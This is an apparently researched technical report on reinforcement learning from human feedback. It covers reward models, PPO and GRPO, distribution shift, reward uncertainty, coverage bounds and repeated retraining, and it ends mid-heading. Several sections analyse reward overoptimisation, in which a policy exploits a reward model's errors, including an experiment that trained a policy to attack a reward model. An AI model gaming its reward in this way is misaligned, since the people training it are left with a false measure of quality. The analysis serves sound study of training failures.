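# How distribution shift and reward uncertainty destabilise reinforcement learning from feedback

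## How training from feedback works, and what can shift or be uncertain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write a rule for one. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, extended it to summarising text, and then used it to build ChatGPT, which made the method famous. It is now one stage of post-training, which turns a language model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

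Most reinforcement learning starts with a fixed rule for assigning reward. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the learner earns a point for each moment the pole stays up. RLHF replaces this rule with a model of human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this replacement first among the differences between RLHF and standard reinforcement learning.

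Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data the model is now applied to. Reward uncertainty means not knowing the true reward of a response, because labels are scarce, noisy or in conflict. Training from feedback involves both. Developers fit the preference model to judgements of outputs from an earlier version of the system, and training then moves the system towards outputs that nobody has judged, where the reward that guides it is least certain.

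### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Training starts from a fixed earlier model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a language model that developers have tuned on human-written examples.

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for a round of training from feedback. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to compare model responses to some 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. In other projects, labellers see two responses and choose the better one.

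The comparisons then train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, in place of a next word. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only score differences enter the formula, so comparisons can never determine the absolute level of the scores, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the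 level by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

In the last step the policy answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels) and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy shifts probability towards responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

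This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls it a "reward-tilted reference". The tilt can be steep. Suppose the reference policy produces some style of answer once in a thousand responses, and the reward model scores that style 0.4 above everything else. With β at 0.05 the odds of the style rise by a factor of $e^{8}$, about 3,000, and it goes from one response in a thousand to three in four. With β at 0.5 the factor is only 2.2 and the style stays rare. The arithmetic is the same whether the 0.4 reflects real quality or a mistake, and the raters will have seen hardly any examples from which the reward model could have learned the difference.

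### How PPO and GRPO make the update

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Developers approach the solution in small steps instead.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in short cycles. The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the reward to expect at each point in a response. This prediction is the baseline, and the score minus the baseline is the advantage. Updates raise the probability of tokens (word fragments) with a positive advantage and lower that of the others.

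A trainer may take several update steps on one batch, and after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO accounts for this with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and clips the ratio to a band around 1. If the band extends 20% on each side, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, nor does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. The objective takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values, so clipping does not limit the correction when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction.

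Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the latest batch. Each new batch resets that starting point, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy throughout training, so clipping does not replace it.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function, a component that is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the paper's experiments, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of a response is its reward minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average cancels the per-prompt constant that comparisons leave undetermined, so the method suits a reward model trained on comparisons.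 Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback, because a group whose scores barely differ produces advantages as large as those of a group whose scores differ widely. A tiny error in the reward can therefore affect an update as much as a large difference in reward would.

### What can shift

Training deliberately changes the policy, which shifts the distribution of responses that the reward model has to score. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) describes the reward model's training data as drawn from a distribution of labelled prompts, with responses sampled from an older policy or a mixture of older policies. The reward model's errors can grow as the current policy's responses become less like those it was trained on. In InstructGPT, for example, most of the comparisons covered outputs from models that had not yet gone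 through reinforcement learning, and only some covered outputs from models that had.

The prompts can also change, even if the policy answers each one as before. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on a mix of customers' prompts and prompts written by labellers, then ran reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone. In current practice, the mix also keeps changing during a run. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) lists the training corpus, curriculum design, difficulty filters and sampling schedulers as influences on which prompts appear at each step. If a filter discards prompts the model already handles well, the prompts depend on the policy, because every improvement changes which ones the filter keeps.

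Unlike other shifts, a change in what people prefer alters the true reward itself. Last year's labels may become wrong even if the prompts and responses stay the same, and adding more labels from that period would not help. Preferences may change for reasons unrelated to the model, or because people who use an assistant adjust their expectations to it.

The remaining shift is between the policy that generates the samples and the policy being updated. Large training systems generate responses on some machines and compute updates on others, and a long task may finish after the policy has changed, so an update may use samples from an older policy. Even with identical weights, the two policies can differ slightly because the sampling and training software may assign different probabilities to the same token (the training-inference mismatch). The reward model may score all of these samples correctly,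 but the update can still be inaccurate because it treats them as the current policy's samples or corrects imperfectly for the difference.

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" in different ways. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) propose tracing a shift to a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the data, such as the starting states, the reward or the way a system carries out its policy. They count faulty execution of a policy as a source of shift, but not a policy's improvement through ordinary training. None of the studies they mapped had tested for faulty execution. Their stricter definition helps identify what caused a failure, but the policy's new responses still differ just as much from the reward model's training data.

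### Why the reward is uncertain

The score that training maximises is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. They differ partly because labels are limited. The number of comparisons in a dataset overstates how much information the dataset holds, because the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses largely repeat each other. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons together as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Pairs that nearly all raters would judge the same way also add little, because in the Bradley-Terry model the information in a comparison scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a rater picks the first response. Other things being equal, a pair that splits raters evenly provides about 25 times as much information as one that 99% of them would judge the same way. Labels also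 reduce error only for the kinds of response they cover.

Labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers chose independently, that figure would mean each picked the better response about 84% of the time. Random errors average out as data accumulates, but a consistent bias does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces the effect of a systematic change in the raters' state through the pipeline. If the reward model absorbs it as a score change of $\Delta r$ between two responses, their relative odds at the optimum change by a factor of $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. With β at 0.05, a bias of 0.1 multiplies those odds by about seven.

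Real disagreement between raters is harder to deal with than noise. If half the raters firmly prefer one response and half prefer the other, the fitted reward model gives both the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability factor or a personal reward function. But they regard it as unsettled whether the target should be the average rater, a subgroup, an individual or some robust compromise, and more labels from the same people cannot answer that question.

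Finally, the reward model may be unable to represent the true reward however much data it gets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single number per response explains every choice. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. A network may also lack features that matter to a judgement, such as whether a cited fact is true. Its average error on labelled pairs can still be small, but optimisation favours the responses whose reward it greatly overestimates.

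Some of these problems disappear when a program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, developers often replace the reward model with a checker that returns 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues consider such rewards less noisy but narrow, since they leave out tone, safety and helpfulness, and rewards of 1 may be rare on hard tasks. Lambert describes them in a lecture as much less prone to exploitation than reward models, and many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Samples from an older or slightly different policy remain a problem, though. Lambert now sees drift from the sampling policy as the main cause of failure in training for long tasks with tools, ahead of drift from the starting model.

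### Three failures

In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. This usually happens because the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, and a change of prompts can add to it. Liu and colleagues give repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results. Because the reward curve cannot reveal the problem, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing the policy with measures not used in its training.

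A changing policy does not always make the reward unreliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge to reward a policy of 1.7 billion parameters, and checked all 25,600 samples in a run against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. The run was short and its questions had definite answers, so it shows that a reward can keep tracking accuracy as the policy changes, but not how often this happens.

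Repeated retraining may never settle, even if each round looks fine by itself. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can indefinitely repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons and training. In a version for mathematics, Shao and colleagues drew new reward-model data from the current policy, mixed in 10% of older data, and then made the current policy the new reference. Resetting the reference means that the KL penalty ties each model to its predecessor rather than to the original, so small changes can add up. Ideally, the rounds approach a stable point, where retraining a model on the data it gives rise to would leave it unchanged. When prompts or preferences respond strongly to each new model, the models may instead swing back and forth or keep drifting.

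Collapse is the most abrupt of the failures. Updates or outputs degenerate, and performance drops and does not recover by itself. The typical trigger is training on samples from an older or slightly different policy. When the sampling policy gave a token a very low probability, even a small absolute difference between the policies can make the importance ratio very large or close to zero, and a few such tokens can distort an update. The damaged policy then generates the next batch. An accurate checker does not prevent this, because the error is in how much weight a sample gets. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) identifies the mismatch between sampling and training software as a significant trigger of collapse on its own.

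## Theory: how a moving policy magnifies reward error

A reward model's measured error is its average error on labelled responses, but training depends on its average error on the responses the policy currently produces. Theorists have worked out how much these two averages can differ, and when a KL penalty keeps them close.

### The coverage bound

Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's score, $r^*$ for the true reward and $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the error. Tang and colleagues take one policy and compare its proxy objective, which training maximises, with the objective it would have if $r^*$ replaced $\hat r$. Both contain the same KL penalty, which cancels, so the gap between them is the average error over the policy's own responses:

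$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(x,y)].$$

Nobody has judged those responses, so the next step is to rewrite the average in terms of the labelled data. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of a prompt and response under the current policy and prompts, divided by their probability under the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. Weighting by $w$ turns one average into the other, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

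$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

The last factor is the root mean squared error on the training data. The factor before it is the coverage coefficient, $C$. Since $w$ always averages 1 over the training data, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ equals 1 plus the variance of $w$, and that variance is the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the two distributions. So

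$$\text{gap} \le C \times \text{training error}, \qquad C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2}.$$

If the distribution has not shifted, $w$ is 1 everywhere and $C$ is also 1. $C$ grows as the policy favours responses that were rare in the labelled data. Tang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $\chi^2$ is finite, and that the policy produces only responses the data source could also have produced.

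Cauchy-Schwarz holds with equality when $w$ is proportional to $e$, that is, when the policy has promoted each response in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it. A policy drifting at random would rarely meet this condition, but training against $\hat r$ pushes the policy roughly towards it, so the worst case matters more here than worst cases usually do.

### One overrated response in a hundred

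Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model overrates one class of them by 0.5. The class has 1% probability under the reference policy, which also supplied the labelled responses. The training error is then $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5^2} = 0.05$. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the class rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$, with these results (KL divergence is in nats, its unit when logarithms are natural):

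| KL coefficient β | Share of the overrated class | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.17 | 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 2.1 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.084 | 80% | 3.2 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With β at 0.5, the policy hardly moves, and the bound is almost four times the actual gap. With β at 0.084, the class makes up 80% of responses, the training error of 0.05 has grown eightfold, and the bound is tight. Most of the growth in error happens over a narrow range of β. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the class's share of responses from 11% to 60%. The true reward never changes in this example, so any gain in proxy reward is error.

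A single noisy label can cause this kind of mistake. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood fit scores it infinitely far above the first, because no other label contradicts that result. A policy trained on those scores settles on a response with a true reward of 0, even though the reward model fits the other 1,000 comparisons well. In practice, developers stop fitting long before a score reaches infinity, but the noisy label still pushes the ranking in the wrong direction.

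### Sampling, clipping and changed prompts

Trainers do not see the proxy objective exactly either. They estimate it from a finite batch, and they often clip the log ratio $\ell = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ inside the KL penalty to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, so that a few extreme samples do not swamp the estimate. (This is separate from PPO's clipping of the importance ratio.) Tang and colleagues bound the total difference between the trainer's estimate and the true objective by the sum of three terms:

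- sampling error, $(1 + 2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\dfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\dfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nk}}\right)$, for $n$ prompts with $k$ responses each, at confidence $1-\delta$;
- reward-shift error, which is the coverage coefficient times the training error;
- KL-clipping error, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(|\ell| - \tau,\, 0)\big]$.

Only the sampling term shrinks as the batch grows. With 10,000 prompts, eight responses to each, β at 0.05 and τ at 10, it is about 0.04 at 95% confidence. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second square root, so they cannot make up for having too few prompts. The formula assumes the policy was fixed before the evaluation, so picking the best of several checkpoints on the same prompts enlarges the sampling term.

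The clipping error depends on how the policy has changed. In the last row of the table, the overrated class is 80 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so its log ratio is about 4.4. With τ at 3, the penalty uses 3 instead of 4.4 for four responses out of five, and the objective is off by about 0.09. Clipping therefore weakens the penalty on the responses the policy has promoted most. A high threshold avoids this but makes the estimate noisier. The sum of the clipping and sampling terms is smallest when the fraction of samples clipped is twice the bracket in the sampling term. That fraction is 4% for the batch above and shrinks as the batch grows.

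Tang and colleagues also split coverage into a part for prompts and a part for the policy, and show that $C$ is at most their product. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of the prompts in reinforcement learning. The prompt part is then $\sqrt{0.4^2/0.1 + 0.6^2/0.9} = 1.41$, even if the policy has not changed. If the policy part is 8, the bound on $C$ rises to 11.3. Labelling more coding questions lowers the prompt part, while a stronger KL penalty lowers the policy part. The policy part is the value for the worst prompt, so it can be large even if the policy has moved far on only one prompt.

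Their notation uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for both the source of the labelled responses and the anchor of the KL penalty. In practice these can be different models. The coverage coefficient then has to compare the policy with the source of the responses, and a small KL divergence from the anchor no longer guarantees that the policy is close to that source.

### Why low training error does not guarantee low regret

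The coverage bound concerns the proxy's error at a given policy. Developers usually care about regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one under the true objective. A short argument connects them. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the proxy objective, so the best policy $\pi^*$ cannot beat it there. Any advantage $\pi^*$ has on the true objective must therefore come from reward error at one policy or the other, which gives

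$$\text{regret} \le \big(C(\hat\pi) + C(\pi^*)\big) \times \text{training error}.$$

Low training error thus ensures low regret only if both coefficients are modest. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, even without this condition, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret for a given data distribution. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

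The two results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on how rare the rarest responses are. A response with probability one in a million can have an error of 1 and add only a millionth to the average absolute error. To rule out such an error, the average has to be smaller than the response's probability. This is unachievable in practice for text, because a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about $10^{-60}$.

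A variant of the earlier example produces a real loss as well as a false gain. Ordinary responses are now worth 0.5 and the rare class is worth 0, but the reward model gives the class a score of 1. The score gap is again 0.5, so with β at 0.084 the class again takes 80% of the probability. The proxy reward rises from about 0.5 to 0.9 while the true reward falls from about 0.5 to 0.1. A developer who tested the reward model on random pairs from the reference policy would find that it ranked only about 2% of them wrongly.

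Could a cleverer training method avoid this? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit for every algorithm that sees the true reward only through an imperfect reward model. They studied the choice of a response at the time of use, where the simplest method, best-of-N, samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. In the notation used here, their result says that for any coverage coefficient from 4 up to the largest possible, there is a true reward, a reward model with the stated training error and a comparison policy with at most that coefficient, such that

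$$\text{regret against the comparison policy} \ge \tfrac{1}{4} \times C \times \text{training error}.$$

With $C$ at 8 and a training error of 0.05, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below 0.1. Here $C$ is the coefficient for the good policy used as the standard of comparison. If the reference policy rarely produces excellent responses, the labelled data contain little information about them, and cautious training cannot make up for that. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that an ordinary reward model with the same average error would do this badly.

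More labels help if they fall on the outputs that the reward model overrates. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model in which a small share of outputs is bad, the reward model overrates all of them, and a label corrects only the output it is attached to. If that share is 1%, spread evenly over 1,000 distinct bad outputs, the paper's formulas imply that even 186,000 labels on ordinary samples would, with 95% probability, leave enough bad outputs uncorrected for strong optimisation to find. About 20,000 labels are enough if the samples come from a distribution that favours outputs an optimised policy might plausibly produce. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so the actual numbers should be smaller, but ordinary sampling still wastes labels because 99 out of 100 go to responses that would not have caused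 problems.

### Why a KL penalty can fail under heavy-tailed error

So far the errors have been bounded. If a few responses have enormous errors, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward while staying very close to the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this is possible whenever the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

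Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to those responses, and leaves everything else in proportion, has a KL divergence of

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-8}} + 0.99 \log\frac{0.99}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.13 \text{ nats},$$

and its average reward rises by at least 100. Moving only 0.1% of the probability, but to errors above a million, costs about 0.02 nats and adds at least 1,000. Each further step out along the tail costs less and gains more. No value of β prevents this, because the penalty is β times a number that shrinks towards zero as the reward grows without limit. The policy meanwhile gives ordinary responses at least 99% of the time, so its true reward is about the same as before.

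With a light tail, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, adding 100 to the reward by moving 1% of the probability would increase the KL divergence by about 100 nats instead of 0.13. This is because the divergence depends on the logarithm of a response's rarity, which grows as fast as the error under an exponential tail but more slowly under a heavy one.

The coverage coefficient rises from about 100 for the first heavy-tailed move to about 1,000 for the second, although the KL divergence falls. This happens because KL divergence averages $\log w$ over the policy's responses, while $C^2$ averages $w$ itself. The larger coefficient still does not make the bound useful, because the mean squared error on the training data is infinite under a $1/t^2$ tail. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming bounded rewards.

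Kwa and colleagues also found conditions under which the KL penalty works. If the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true reward without bound. The theorem relies heavily on independence, which they concede real reward models seem to violate. In one of their counterexamples, the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but occur only among responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours middling responses with large errors over excellent ones.

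To see whether reward error is light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests light-tailed error without proving it. Still, heavy tails are probably not the usual explanation for overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that error and true reward depend on each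 other.

A reward model's tail can change during training, though, because it depends on which responses the policy produces. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a policy to attack one, feeding the policy's tokens directly to the reward model without the prompt. With a KL penalty, the reward distribution developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The experiment was designed to provoke this, so it shows that training can create the dangerous case but gives little evidence about how often ordinary training does.

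Zhang and colleagues propose a penalty on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large values of $w$. This divergence becomes the KL divergence as its order approaches 1. At order 2 it is the logarithm of $C^2$, so it penalises the loss of coverage directly. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the gain in reward finite when the tail shrinks like $e^{-t^\theta}$, including the heavy-tailed cases where θ is below 1. The theorem does not cover the $1/t^2$ tail, which is heavier still. Capping the reward is simpler and also removes the problem, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error where extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading system.

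### How much movement the preference data can support

If distance from the reference policy is risky, the amount that is worth having should depend on how well the data pin down the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, made this precise by reducing training to a selection problem. The possible responses have true rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. Labellers supply $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without regard to the rewards. A policy may then move at most $D$ nats from a reference policy whose choices are unrelated to reward. Its gain in true reward satisfies

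$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The first is that shifting a normal distribution by $D$ nats raises its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, no matter how much is known about the reward. The second is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. On average, the best of $2pM$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that achieve the same growth rate up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels.

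The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of movement. Returns diminish quickly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain by only 37%.

In this model, moving beyond that budget does harm when the reward model gives overconfident scores to responses with little evidence behind them, which is the reason for penalising uncertain rewards. If the reward model instead gave each response its expected true reward given the data, the proxy would be right on average for whatever policy maximised it, and a bigger budget would bring no benefit but no harm.

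Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human rater. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For each smaller model, they found the N that gave best-of-N the highest true reward on 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best N, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ did. The results are therefore strong evidence that growth is very slow, but weaker evidence for the exact formula $\sqrt{\log M}$.

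Unlike real training, the experiment also never updated a policy. It only chose among, or reweighted, 8,192 stored responses to each prompt. The strongest selection, best of 8,192, counts as about 8 nats. The dataset grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of collecting more labels on the same prompts. The theory assumes the comparison pairs are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a developer who gathers new comparisons on the current policy's responses.

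### What upper bounds cannot show

The actual damage can be far smaller than an upper bound. If the policy with a coverage coefficient of 8 had moved to a different rare class, one that the reward model scores correctly, the coefficient, the training error and the bound of 0.40 would be the same, but the actual gap would be about 0.001. The coefficient measures how far the policy has moved from the labelled data, but not whether the reward model makes errors where the policy has moved.

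The bound is often uninformative at the distances common in practice. For a policy $D$ nats from the labelled data, $C$ is at least $e^{D/2}$. With a training error of 0.05, the bound passes 1, the largest possible error for a reward between 0 and 1, by about 6 nats. For best of 8,192, $C$ is about 64 and the bound is 3.2. A growing bound also does not imply that the error grows. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N weakens as N increases, but *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives one that stays finite for large N by using the reward model's largest error instead of its average.

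Developers cannot read the inputs off their data either. Because comparisons fix only differences in reward, preference labels do not reveal the absolute error in the coverage bound. Dandapanthula and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty with a bound that uses the variance of the error, which stays the same if every score shifts by a constant. In the report's notation it reads

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta} \times w_{\max} \times \text{variance of the error on the labelled distribution},$$

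where $w_{\max}$ is the largest value of $w$ for any policy on the path between the one trained on the proxy and the one trained on the true reward. In the 1% example with β at 0.084, this gives about 1.2. The actual regret is 0.27, all of it KL penalty incurred for no improvement. The variance still depends on true rewards, which someone has to measure for at least a sample of responses.

All of these bounds apply to a policy at a single moment and don't account for how training reached it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where the path matters. The starting model assigns the best response half as much probability as a good but inferior one, and divides the rest equally among worthless responses. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, shifts probability away from the worthless responses and raises the inferior response's probability relative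 to the best one's. Expected reward rises at every step of this phase. But before the policy can end within a small distance η of the highest possible reward, the probability of the best response must first fall to the order of $e^{-1/(4\sqrt{\eta})}$. For η = 0.0001, that expression is about one in 70 billion, and recovering from such a fall takes many more updates.

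## Theory: when drift makes repeated learning settle, cycle or diverge

The bounds so far apply to one policy and one set of labels. A developer who repeatedly releases a model, collects new data and retrains produces a sequence of models, each of which may change the data used to train the next. Whether the sequence settles depends mainly on how strongly each model affects the data.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

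A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and analyse what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the resulting data. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that follows its release. Each round of retraining chooses

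$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\text{loss}(z;\theta)\big],$$

and a stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- the sensitivity ε: moving the parameters by a distance of 1 shifts the data distribution by at most ε, measured as the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other;
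- the smoothness $L$: moving a data point, or the parameters, by a distance of 1 changes the slope of the loss by at most $L$;
- the strong convexity $c$: the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as the bowl $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

If $\varepsilon < c/L$, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\rho = \varepsilon L/c$. Ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,000 when $\rho$ is 0.5, but the same reduction can take 135 rounds when $\rho$ is 0.95.

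The proof compares two models a distance $d$ apart, whose data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. Retraining on each distribution gives a new model that minimises the loss on that distribution, so the slope of the loss there is zero. On the other distribution, the slope at the same point is at most $L \varepsilon d$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $c$, the two retrained models are at most $\varepsilon L d/c$ apart. Each round of retraining therefore turns a gap of $d$ into a gap of at most $\rho d$, where $\rho = \varepsilon L/c$. If $\rho$ is below 1, repeated retraining converges from any starting model to the same model, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

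Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the loss is squared error. The outcome is 0 when the forecast is ½ or higher and 1 when it is lower. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable point exists. The outcome jumps at ½, so no finite ε describes the response. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and data from Wisconsin show a jump in graduation at that threshold.

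In the other counterexample, the data respond smoothly to the released model, and the response can be as weak as one likes. The loss is $L y\theta$, with θ between −1 and 1, and releasing θ makes $y$ equal to εθ. Suppose the developer releases θ = 0.1. Then $y$ is positive, so a lower θ always gives a lower loss, and retraining picks −1. That makes $y$ negative, so the next round picks 1, and the model alternates between the two extremes from then on. There is a stable point at 0, but retraining reaches it only by starting there. Because the loss is linear in θ, with $c = 0$, even a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one extreme to the other.

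The theorem concerns supervised prediction, and applying it to reward models or to performative reinforcement learning, where a policy changes the environment it acts in, requires further assumptions. It also leaves out memory, because the basic framework assumes that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one released (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). People whose expectations build up over several versions of an assistant would not fit that assumption, although stateful extensions of the framework exist.

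### A one-line example

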